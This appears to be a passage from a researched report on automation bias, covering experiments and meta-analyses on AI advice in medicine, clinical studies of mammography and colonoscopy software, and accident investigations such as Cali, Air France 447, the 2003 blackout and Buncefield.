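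Workers probably missed many of the errors because they didn't understand the task. They caught 82% of simple typing errors but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about which emissions count. No group extracted the figures without suggestions, so the experiment can't separate these misunderstandings from automation bias. Workers spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether it was right or wrong, whereas in AutoCAMS, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had slowed down.

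Results from online workers may exaggerate the problem in professional work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. However, the physicians in Qazi's study and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were also experts doing familiar kinds of task, and they followed a good deal of wrong advice.

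### Whether the pair beats its better member

These experiments mostly show how bad advice hurts, but organisations also want to know whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would score at about the 41st percentile of the better member's results.

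The average includes both gains and losses. Adding the AI tended to improve on people's performance when they were better than the AI at a task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to worsen its performance. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required people to make a decision, while tasks such as writing looked more promising.

If deference to machines were the main problem, we would expect it to do the most damage where the person is the better judge, but the pairs gained there. A pair that does worse than a superior AI has usually rejected some of its correct advice. Matching such an AI is also a harsh standard, because by Meyer and Kuchar's calculation even an ideal user adds almost nothing to an aid that is much better than she is. A few wrongly rejected recommendations are therefore enough to make the pair do worse than the AI alone.

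A later trial had the same result with a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model used little of what it could have contributed, whether because they rejected its suggestions or did not ask it the right questions.

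More recent findings are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' handling of patient care. It suggests that benefits may be larger when doctors receive training or work with the model in a more structured way. Its own experiment, in which an AI made suggestions while the doctor was talking to the patient, showed a sign of over-reliance. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes new research in which people still made less use of good advice than they could have.

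### What carries over to newer models

Only two of the five experiments on wrong advice described in detail here used a language model at all.

| Experiment | Where the advice came from | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o, with errors added by the researchers | Half of the cases |
| Gaube and colleagues | Human experts, sometimes labelled as AI | Some of the cases |
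| Kahn and colleagues | The researchers, labelled as an AI or a human analyst | About half of the rounds |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Step 3.5 Flash | Nearly always |
| Beck and colleagues | The researchers, labelled as AI | Four of the last seven tables |

Because the researchers chose or planted the errors, a better model would not make the results obsolete. They concern what people do when the advice is wrong, which depends more on the reader, the label and the writing than on the model's average skill. Newer models do change how often people face wrong advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the others. With advice from those models, the same eagerness to answer might well have raised participants' accuracy.

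Making a model's errors rarer can greatly reduce the harm they do to average performance. If a flawed recommendation lowers a physician's score on a case by 23 points, as estimated in Qazi's trial, a model that is wrong on half the cases lowers her average score by about 12 points. A model that is wrong on 2% of cases lowers it by about half a point, and its correct advice would probably more than make up for that.

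Physicians may, however, check a better model's advice less carefully, just as pilots probably monitor a more reliable aid less. They also can't easily predict where the remaining errors will be. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks while doing well at difficult ones, so a good answer to a hard question doesn't reliably predict a good answer to an easy one. The group that ran the GPT-4o trial has since tested a way of prompting physicians to check the advice. Its protocol, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), mentions the newer ChatGPT-5.1.

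## Studies of decision support in everyday clinical use

In most of the experiments, researchers chose how often the aid was wrong, and no patient was at risk. Researchers can compare those results with everyday practice by studying mammography software, because American clinics used it on very large numbers of women and cancer registries recorded who turned out to have the disease.

### Mammography software in American clinics

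The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. The next year, the public insurer Medicare began to pay more for readings that used CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. There was little evidence at the time that CAD made radiologists more accurate.

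Fenton and colleagues published a large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography in 2007. According to NEJM Clinician, it covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 centres between 1998 and 2002, and 2,351 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven centres introduced CAD during the study. At those centres, specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so radiologists recalled about three more healthy women in every hundred. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from about one in 24 to about one in 31.

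Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the rate of cancer detection stayed the same. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, rose slightly, but Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* notes that chance could explain the increase. The radiologists seem to have acted on too many of the software's false marks, rather than become less careful when it marked nothing.

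CAD was new to the seven centres, so its users may have needed practice. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues studied digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities in a later period, 2003 to 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Screening examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
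| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recalls per 100 examinations | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |

All of these differences could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit. The increase in recalls found in Fenton's study was also no longer present.

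One comparison did suggest harm. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among those women as in the whole study, the 89.6% figure is based on about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, partly because radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases.

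The two groups of women also differed in the time since their last mammogram, although the paper's text describes them as similar. Its table shows a gap of one year for 73% of the women screened with CAD, compared with 58% of those screened without it. Tumours that have had longer to grow are usually easier to see, so the longer gaps among women screened without CAD would make unaided reading look better. The researchers adjusted for this difference but could not adjust for everything that led a clinic to use CAD.

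Several explanations fit a finding of no benefit. Radiologists may have ignored the marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The harm from missing marks may have roughly offset the benefit of correct ones, as in the UK reader trial. Or CAD may have helped slightly, but the women screened without it had cancers that were easier to find. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know where the software placed its marks and what each radiologist thought before seeing them, but Lehman and colleagues worked from radiologists' final assessments and the cancers diagnosed later.

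### A randomised trial with newer software

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) avoided the problem of unlike groups by randomly assigning half of 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening and half to the usual reading by two radiologists.

In the MASAI trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings on the images. The trial therefore tested a whole way of organising screening, in which one radiologist instead of two read most women's examinations.

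| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection figures and reports that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, false positives were 1.5% in both groups. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results, including the interval cancer figures, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers surface between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The researchers aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI support,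 but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial met its aim but did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

With AI support, radiologists detected about 75 more cancers in a group of some 53,000 women, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found many of the other extra cancers at the next screening round. Some might never have caused harm, but that is less likely to be the whole explanation because the gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

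These results are much better than those of the older American software, but they don't rule out automation bias, because gains on the cancers the software recognises can outweigh losses on those it doesn't. The following example uses MASAI's overall sensitivities, but the division into two groups is invented.

| | Cancers | Found by two radiologists without AI | Found with AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
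| Software gives a high score | 800 | 600 | 725 |
| Software gives a low score | 200 | 138 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

AI support increases the number of detected cancers by 67 overall but reduces it by 58 among cancers that the software scored low. If low scores were concentrated in one kind of patient, the overall increase would also hide a shift of risk to that group.

Such losses are plausible in MASAI because a low score removes the second reader, and the remaining reader can probably infer that the software scored the risk as low. In the Norwegian data analysed in *Performance across different versions*, what appears to be the same version of the software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers, although many of the interval cancers may not have been visible on the images.

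Researchers could check whether these losses occurred by running the software on the stored images of the women screened without AI and identifying the cancers it would have scored low. They could then compare how many such cancers radiologists found in each group. Because the women were assigned at random, a large difference would be good evidence that the AI-supported procedure caused it. To separate the effect of losing the second reader from the software's influence on the first, the trial would need a third group, in which a single radiologist read the images without seeing the score or the marks.

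Experts can also re-examine the images of interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, did this for 119 cases from a Swiss programme and judged that 37 (31%) showed visible signs of cancer. Re-examination identifies errors that a reader might have avoided, but it overcounts them if knowing the outcome makes a faint shadow look suspicious. It also can't show whether the original reader dismissed a sign because the software hadn't flagged it.

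### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and removes them. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that software that marks possible growths on the screen raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

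Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use AI during colonoscopy perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and after that, the examination date determined whether it was on. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months or so before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI was introduced.

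The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after.

The main objection is that patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. That corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to about 21.5%, so differences in age and sex do not account for the drop.

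The increase in workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The study recorded 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Endoscopists who do many more examinations may search less thoroughly in each, and the statistical model did not include workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against attributing the drop to AI alone.

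No one has closely replicated the study yet. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
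|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, and among the experienced endoscopists, three found fewer polyps than before and three found more. However, the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could miss a decline limited to small polyps. The Polish results are consistent with such a decline.

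Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and others that is closer to the Polish design, because it tracked examinations done without AI after doctors had started using AI in other examinations. Detection did not decline, and the doctors who already found the most adenomas kept improving. But the study lasted three years, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

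### How lost skill weakens checking

An endoscopist shows automation bias if she stops searching because the AI has marked nothing. Loss of skill is a separate problem, which shows when the AI is off and she has no output to accept. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a decline in a clinician's existing abilities caused by less independent practice, and treats automation bias as one of its causes.

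The doctors may have changed how they search rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like, since a few months seems too short for people with decades of experience to forget that. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people moved their eyes less when they used the AI, perhaps because they waited for it to draw a box. A doctor who kept that habit on days without AI would find fewer adenomas, but could probably recover faster than one who had become worse at recognising them.

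In either case, her checks catch fewer errors. This also gives her less reason to spend time on checking, and her skill may decline further with less practice. She may examine the whole bowel as instructed and still overlook an adenoma that the AI missed. A rule requiring her to check everything can't restore her ability to notice what is wrong.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

With prescribing software, the more visible problem is that doctors reject its advice. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined three years of warnings about medicines that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 warnings (78%). Reviewers checked the medical records for 289 of these overrides and judged only 85 (29%) appropriate. If the sample is typical, prescribers wrongly overrode more than half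 of all the warnings.

Prescribers may have ignored good warnings because they saw so many others. The kidney warnings made up only 2% of the 197,288 alerts the system produced in those years. The 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest.

Physicians are right to override other alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* studied a system that raised an alert for about one medication order in ten. The researchers picked 20 medicines whose alerts physicians frequently overrode and reviewed 382 cases. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a physician who dismissed all of these alerts would have been right 93% of the time. This figure is a poor guide to the whole system because of how the medicines were chosen, but it shows why a high override rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

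In the same sample, some physicians may have made the opposite error, changing a reasonable prescription because of an irrelevant alert. Physicians had not overridden 182 of the 382 alerts, and at least 154 of those 182 were irrelevant, since only 28 of the 382 were relevant. They may have had other reasons for changing the prescriptions, though. The researchers selected similar numbers of overridden and accepted alerts, so the figures don't measure how often physicians accept alerts.

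*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90% and dismissing alerts can become a habit. Rates this high are hard to reconcile with the claim that people generally trust computers too much. The students who accepted false alerts in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues had little experience of such systems and, unlike doctors who have dismissed hundreds of alerts at work, believed that the alerts were highly accurate.

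Override rates measure only what doctors do when an alert appears. A doctor may dismiss nine alerts out of ten, which is too many, and still rely too much on the same system by assuming that a prescription is safe when no alert appears.

### What the clinician would have done alone

If a hospital later learns the true diagnosis, it can check whether the aid and the clinician were each right. But it usually doesn't know what the clinician would have decided without the aid, so it can't separate the errors the aid caused from those she would have made anyway.

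Suppose a hospital finds 100 tumours that its software and its radiologists both missed. If the radiologists would have missed 90 of them without the software, the software caused the other 10 misses. If they would have missed only 30, it caused 70. The hospital's records could be identical in both cases.

Some failures leave even less evidence. An adenoma that nobody sees does not count toward the detection rate, and the patient may not develop cancer for years, if ever. Studies of overrides do not include dangerous prescriptions that trigger no alert, so they miss the omission errors that Lyell and colleagues produced in the laboratory.

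Random assignment allows aided and unaided decisions to be compared across groups of patients, but not for any one patient. Another design records the radiologists' judgment of each case before the AI can influence it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. A programme that works this way can then look for harm in how the meeting changes the radiologists' decisions. However, two people must still read every image, so the programme gives up most of the reduction in workload that MASAI achieved.

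Even a recorded unaided judgment may differ from what the clinician would have decided if she had never used the aid. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 30% of examinations with AI. That is 7.6 points above the 22.4% that the Polish doctors achieved without AI after its introduction, but only 1.6 points above the 28.4% they achieved before it. If the AI caused the drop, a trial in which the same doctors alternate between days with and without it would overstate its benefit, because 6 of the 7.6 points would only offset that drop.

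## Accident reports from aviation, industry and hospitals

Clinical records rarely show how a particular error happened. Accident investigators can often follow one error almost second by second, using voice recordings, computer memory and interviews. They try to establish what the system showed, what else the people could see and what nobody checked. They find it harder to work out whether the people or the machine would have failed alone.

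### The wrong beacon near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain while descending towards Cali in Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, found no fault in the aircraft and ruled out the weather as a factor (*Cali Accident Report*, 1996).

The flight was about two hours late. The pilots had expected to fly past the airport and land from the south, but less than five minutes before the crash the controller offered them a straight-in landing from the north. They accepted after a four-second discussion. They then had to find a different chart, enter a new route in the flight computer and lose height quickly.

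The new chart used the letter R for Rozo, a radio beacon close to the runway. One of the pilots typed R into the computer, which listed 12 beacons with that code, nearest first. He selected the first, Romeo, in Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains while still descending.

Rozo was not on the list. Colombia had given both beacons the code R, but the database could hold only one under that code, and the company that compiled it had chosen the beacon in the larger city. The crew did not know that they could call up Rozo only by typing its full name. By the coordinates in the computer's memory, Rozo was about 31 nautical miles from Tulua, the beacon the aircraft had just passed, and Romeo was about 132. A complete list would have put Rozo, the nearer beacon, first. Aeronautica Civil therefore considered it logical for the pilot to choose the top entry.

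The pilots had other evidence. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the map display showed a white dashed line running off the map to the east-northeast before they confirmed the turn. The airport was to the south. The airline required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before changing course through the computer, and whoever selected Romeo did neither. The printed flight plan also warned of "critical terrain" during the descent. The crew had a chart of the area showing the heights of the peaks, but they do not seem to have looked at it.

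Investigators could not establish whether either pilot saw the dashed line. The flight recorder did not store which map or scale each pilot had on his display, and nobody knows which of them typed the letter. The record would have been the same whether a pilot never looked at the map or looked without taking in the line's direction. The AutoCAMS researchers could tell these two failures apart only because they logged every click and questioned people immediately afterwards.

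An earlier entry made it harder for the crew to recover. When the controller cleared the flight to Cali, the captain entered a direct route into the computer, which removed every point in between from the display. One of them was Tulua, where the new approach began. The captain kept searching the computer for Tulua after the aircraft had passed it. After flying east for about a minute, the crew turned right to get back in line with the runway, but by then a mountain was between the aircraft and the runway.

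A ground-proximity alarm sounded 13 seconds before the voice recording ended. The crew applied full power and raised the nose, but did not retract the speedbrakes, the wing panels that slow an aircraft down. An initial study suggested that if the pilots had retracted them one second into the climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point where it first struck the trees.

The turn towards Romeo was a commission error, since the map and the coordinates contradicted the choice. It is less clear whether it was also an inherited error or an interaction error. If the aid's advice was the first entry on the list, the aid was wrong and the crew inherited its error. A crew steering by chart and radio would probably not have turned towards Bogotá. However, the computer also held the correct approach to the new runway and would have guided the aircraft along it if the pilots had selected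 it. In that case, the crew and the computer would each have been right alone, which makes this an interaction error. It arose because the chart and the database used different names for the same beacon.

### The flight-director bars on Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The evidence that an automated aid misled the pilots is much weaker than in the Cali crash. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, treats the aid as one possible influence among several.

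The captain was resting, and two copilots were flying at night at high altitude when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

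The flight director is a set of green bars in the centre of each pilot's main display that show which way to steer. After the autopilot disconnected, it stayed off unless a pilot switched it on again, but the bars disappeared when the speed readings disagreed and came back without any action by the crew.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Flight-director bars | Other signals |
|---|---|---|
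| 3 | Disappear | |
| About 4 | | Brief first stall warning |
| 12 to 16 | Return, aiming for the cruising altitude | |
| 21 to 31 | Return, aiming for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute | |
| 37 to 38 | Return, aiming for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute | |
| 42 to 95 | Return, with the same aim | Second stall warning at 46 seconds, then shaking that was probably due to the stall |

The BEA thought that the bars could have influenced the pilot, especially in how he responded to the stall warning. They were prominent, and their return suggested that their guidance was valid again. Just before the second stall warning, they indicated slightly more nose-up. Their earlier target of 6,000 feet a minute matched the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing, so the bars may have directed the pilot to continue a climb that his own mistake had caused.

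The timing suggests that the bars were not the original cause. The pilot began pulling as soon as the autopilot disconnected, before the bars had disappeared and reappeared with a climb as their target. When they first reappeared with such a target, they indicated that the nose should go down, and his inputs briefly matched. The bars also disappeared and reappeared in earlier incidents that the BEA studied, none of which ended in a crash.

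The flight recorder did not capture what the flight director was doing, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). Investigators had to calculate the positions of the bars from other data, and for some seconds they could work out only the upper limit of a bar's position.

BEA offers several other reasons why the pilot may have kept pulling. He was startled, and the aircraft had just lost about 300 feet. Before the failure he had wanted to climb, perhaps towards the clear sky at the edge of the cloud. He may also have feared flying too fast, because the only speed limit in the messages on the crew's screen was a maximum. These explanations could all be true, and a pilot who was pulling for one of these reasons might have found the bars reassuring.

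The copilot at the controls had plenty of evidence against climbing. The altitude readings were rising, and the other copilot told him he was climbing and asked him to go down. The stall warning was a synthetic voice repeating "stall". But another alert, for leaving the cruising altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the second stall warning and may have made it hard to take in anything else. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which included switching off the flight directors, and neither read out the bars' changing targets.

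If the bars did influence the pilot, he made a commission error, because the stall warning contradicted them. He may not have inherited the error from the bars, though, since he had started pulling without their help and might have stalled the aircraft even with no bars on the display. He also failed to act on the stall warning, which was correct. He may have disbelieved it in the same minute that he followed the bars, because crews in nearly all the earlier incidents in which the warning sounded had found it surprising and irrelevant.

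In the newspaper article *Final verdict on Air France 447*, Popham (2012) wrote that the flight director's failure had helped bring the aircraft down, but the chain of events in BEA's synopsis doesn't mention the flight director.

### A silent alarm and a stuck gauge

In the aviation cases the aid displayed something misleading. Operators can also go wrong when it displays nothing new.

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread across eight US states and part of Canada. It began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. According to IT World Canada, FirstEnergy's control room used a program that gave operators visual and audible signals of events on the grid. That afternoon the program stopped. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the stoppage to a fault in software of about four million lines of code.

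The alarm program failed at about 2:14 p.m., but nothing on the operators' screens showed that the alarms had stopped. Without alarms, the screens looked the same as they would have if the grid had no problems. Roughly 50 minutes later FirstEnergy lost the first of three major lines, and by 3:41 it had lost the other two. EE Power's *DOE report says blackout was FirstEnergy's fault* explains that the lines had short-circuited on trees the company had failed to trim. The wider collapse began shortly after 4 p.m.

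The operators had other sources of information about the grid. Measurements were still reaching the control room, so they could have called up the state of each line on their screens, which had become slow. Neighbouring grid operators telephoned about lines that had tripped. Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed and were trying to restart them, but they did not make sure that the operators knew the alarms were gone.

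This was an omission error, probably inherited from the alarm program, which alone would have missed all three lines. Operators who had never had such a program would have had to keep checking the lines themselves and would probably have noticed that at least one was out. They might still have failed to save the grid, since they would also have had to cut customers' power in time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented, but it based that conclusion on much more than the alarms, including the trees and poor training.

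Operators at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London had better reason to doubt their aid. On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank there overflowed, and the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died. British regulators published their account in 2011 as *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*

The tank's gauge stuck at about three in the morning while petrol was flowing in, and the display kept showing the tank as only partly full. The high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch should have cut off the flow when the petrol reached the top, but it could not work because staff had not fitted a padlock that held its test lever in the operating position. The tank began to overflow about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and the explosion followed at about six.

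A gauge reading that stays flat while petrol flows into the tank is evidence that the gauge is broken. The supervisor could also have used the flow rate to estimate when the tank would be full. But he had other tanks and pipelines to manage, and only one screen for the gauging system, so he could easily have been looking at something else.

Learned carelessness does not explain this case well, because the gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. The staff had found ways to free it and carried on. They could depend on the gauge without thinking it was reliable, as long as they expected one of the alarms to sound and did not realise that most of the alarms would fail whenever the gauge did.

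The overflow was again an omission error. The automatic system alone would have failed, since both the gauge and the switch were useless. A supervisor with no gauge would probably have calculated the filling time and sent someone to measure the level, so the error seems to have been inherited from the automatic system. The regulators placed much of the responsibility on the companies that supplied, installed and maintained the equipment and managed the site.

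Operators can also wrongly dismiss automated warnings, as they did in the oil spill at Marshall, Michigan. An Enbridge pipeline broke there on 25 July 2010 during a planned shutdown, setting off alarms in the control room. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2012 report, the operators attributed the alarms to vapour bubbles in the pipe, which can produce similar readings, and restarted the pumps twice. The restarts accounted for about 81% of the roughly 840,000 gallons that escaped. The operators learned of the spill only when a gas company worker reported it more than 17 hours after the break.

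The operators at Marshall dismissed correct alarms, so this was a missed rescue and not automation bias. They had reason to doubt the alarms, since vapour had set them off before, but their distrust let the oil flow for hours. The earlier petrol overflow at Buncefield happened because operators depended on alarms.

### A scan that confirmed the wrong dose

In 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center received 38 and a half tablets of a common antibiotic instead of one. He had a seizure but survived. Robert Wachter, a physician at the hospital, describes the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

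The doctor first ordered 5 mg per kilogram for a patient who weighed 38.6 kg, or 193 mg. The tablets contain 160 mg, so a pharmacist asked her to re-enter the order for a whole tablet. She typed 160, but the field was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the computer multiplied 160 by the patient's weight and calculated a dose of more than 6,000 mg.

The software then warned the doctor about the overdose. She dismissed the alert, and so did the pharmacist who reviewed the order. Both were used to seeing many alerts that did not matter, and the warning about a dose nearly 39 times too high looked much like a warning about one slightly too high. A pharmacy robot packed the tablets.

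At the bedside, a nurse who normally worked on another unit thought the number of tablets was strange. She scanned the bar codes, and the system confirmed that this was the right medicine, in the right quantity, for this patient. The scan correctly matched the tablets to the order, but it did not check whether the dose ordered was right, and it was wrong. Calling the pharmacist or the doctor, or looking up the usual dose in a reference book, might have caught the mistake.

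The doctor and the nurse made different kinds of error. The doctor already knew the right dose when she dismissed the alert, and on paper she would have written "160 mg". The alert was also correct, so the result was an interaction error. The nurse made a commission error, and probably an inherited one. Her doubt was correct, and without a scanner to settle it she would have been more likely to ask someone. But Wachter also describes pressures unrelated to the scanner, such as being on an unfamiliar ward and not wanting to look foolish, which might have stopped her from asking anyway.

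### How the cases sort

Several of the accidents contain more than one decision about an aid, and the decisions fall under different labels.

| Decision | Omission or commission | Aid alone | People alone | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cali: selecting Romeo | Commission | Wrong list, but right stored approach | Probably right | Inherited or interaction |
| Air France 447: following the bars, if the pilot did | Commission | Wrong | Unknown | Inherited or shared |
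| Air France 447: not acting on the stall warning | Neither | Right | Unknown | Missed rescue or interaction |
| Blackout: trusting the silent alarms | Omission | Wrong | Probably right | Inherited |
| Buncefield: trusting the gauge and its alarms | Omission | Wrong | Probably right | Inherited |
| Marshall: explaining the alarms away | Neither | Right | Probably wrong | Missed rescue |
| UCSF: dismissing the overdose alert | Neither | Right | Right | Interaction |
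| UCSF: accepting the scan | Commission | Wrong | Probably right | Inherited |

In three of the eight decisions, people rejected or ignored a correct warning. Two of those three occurred in accidents that writers also cite as examples of too much trust in machines. Anyone who counts each accident only once, as a case of automation bias, will miss those two decisions.

Estimates of how people would have done without the aid rest mostly on judgment. Investigators cannot rerun an accident with the aid removed. It is not even clear what removing it would mean, because in both the Cali crash and the prescribing error the aid helped create the situation in which people had to check it. Without a flight computer, the Cali crew might have refused the new runway as too much work in too little time. Without electronic prescribing, there would have been no field to set to the wrong unit.

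### Hindsight

An investigator knows which of the many things in a control room mattered, but the people in it did not know at the time. Aeronautica Civil lists "numerous cues" that should have led the Cali crew to break off the approach, including their trouble finding two beacons and their turn away from the published course. Yet the investigators also think it likely that both pilots had accepted similar last-minute offers before and landed safely, even though they would have been rushed on those flights too.

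The investigators judged the controller less harshly than the pilots. The captain asked him two questions that made little sense and gave two position reports that did not fit the time. The controller later explained that he had found one request illogical but lacked the English to question it. He also had no radar, and the investigators concluded that he could not have been expected to recognise the danger. The difference in judgment may be fair, because the pilots had far more information than he did. But Aeronautica Civil also set the rules he worked under, so readers have reason to examine its judgment of him carefully.

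The BEA went further than most investigators to guard against hindsight. It examined earlier flights to judge whether another crew would have responded in the same way. When earlier crews lost airspeed readings at cruising altitude, none carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and hardly any believed the stall warning. So we can learn little about the particular pilots of Flight 447 from these two lapses. This method requires records of similar flights, and there was no such comparison for the Cali crew's use of the letter R.

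### The flights that nobody investigates

Accident reports don't show how often people made the same mistake and caught it, so they can't by themselves show how often checking fails. For example, an accident caused by selecting a wrong beacon would produce the same report whether crews had noticed 999 of 1,000 such mistakes or one of two. The first record would suggest that checking nearly always works, and the second that it fails half the time.

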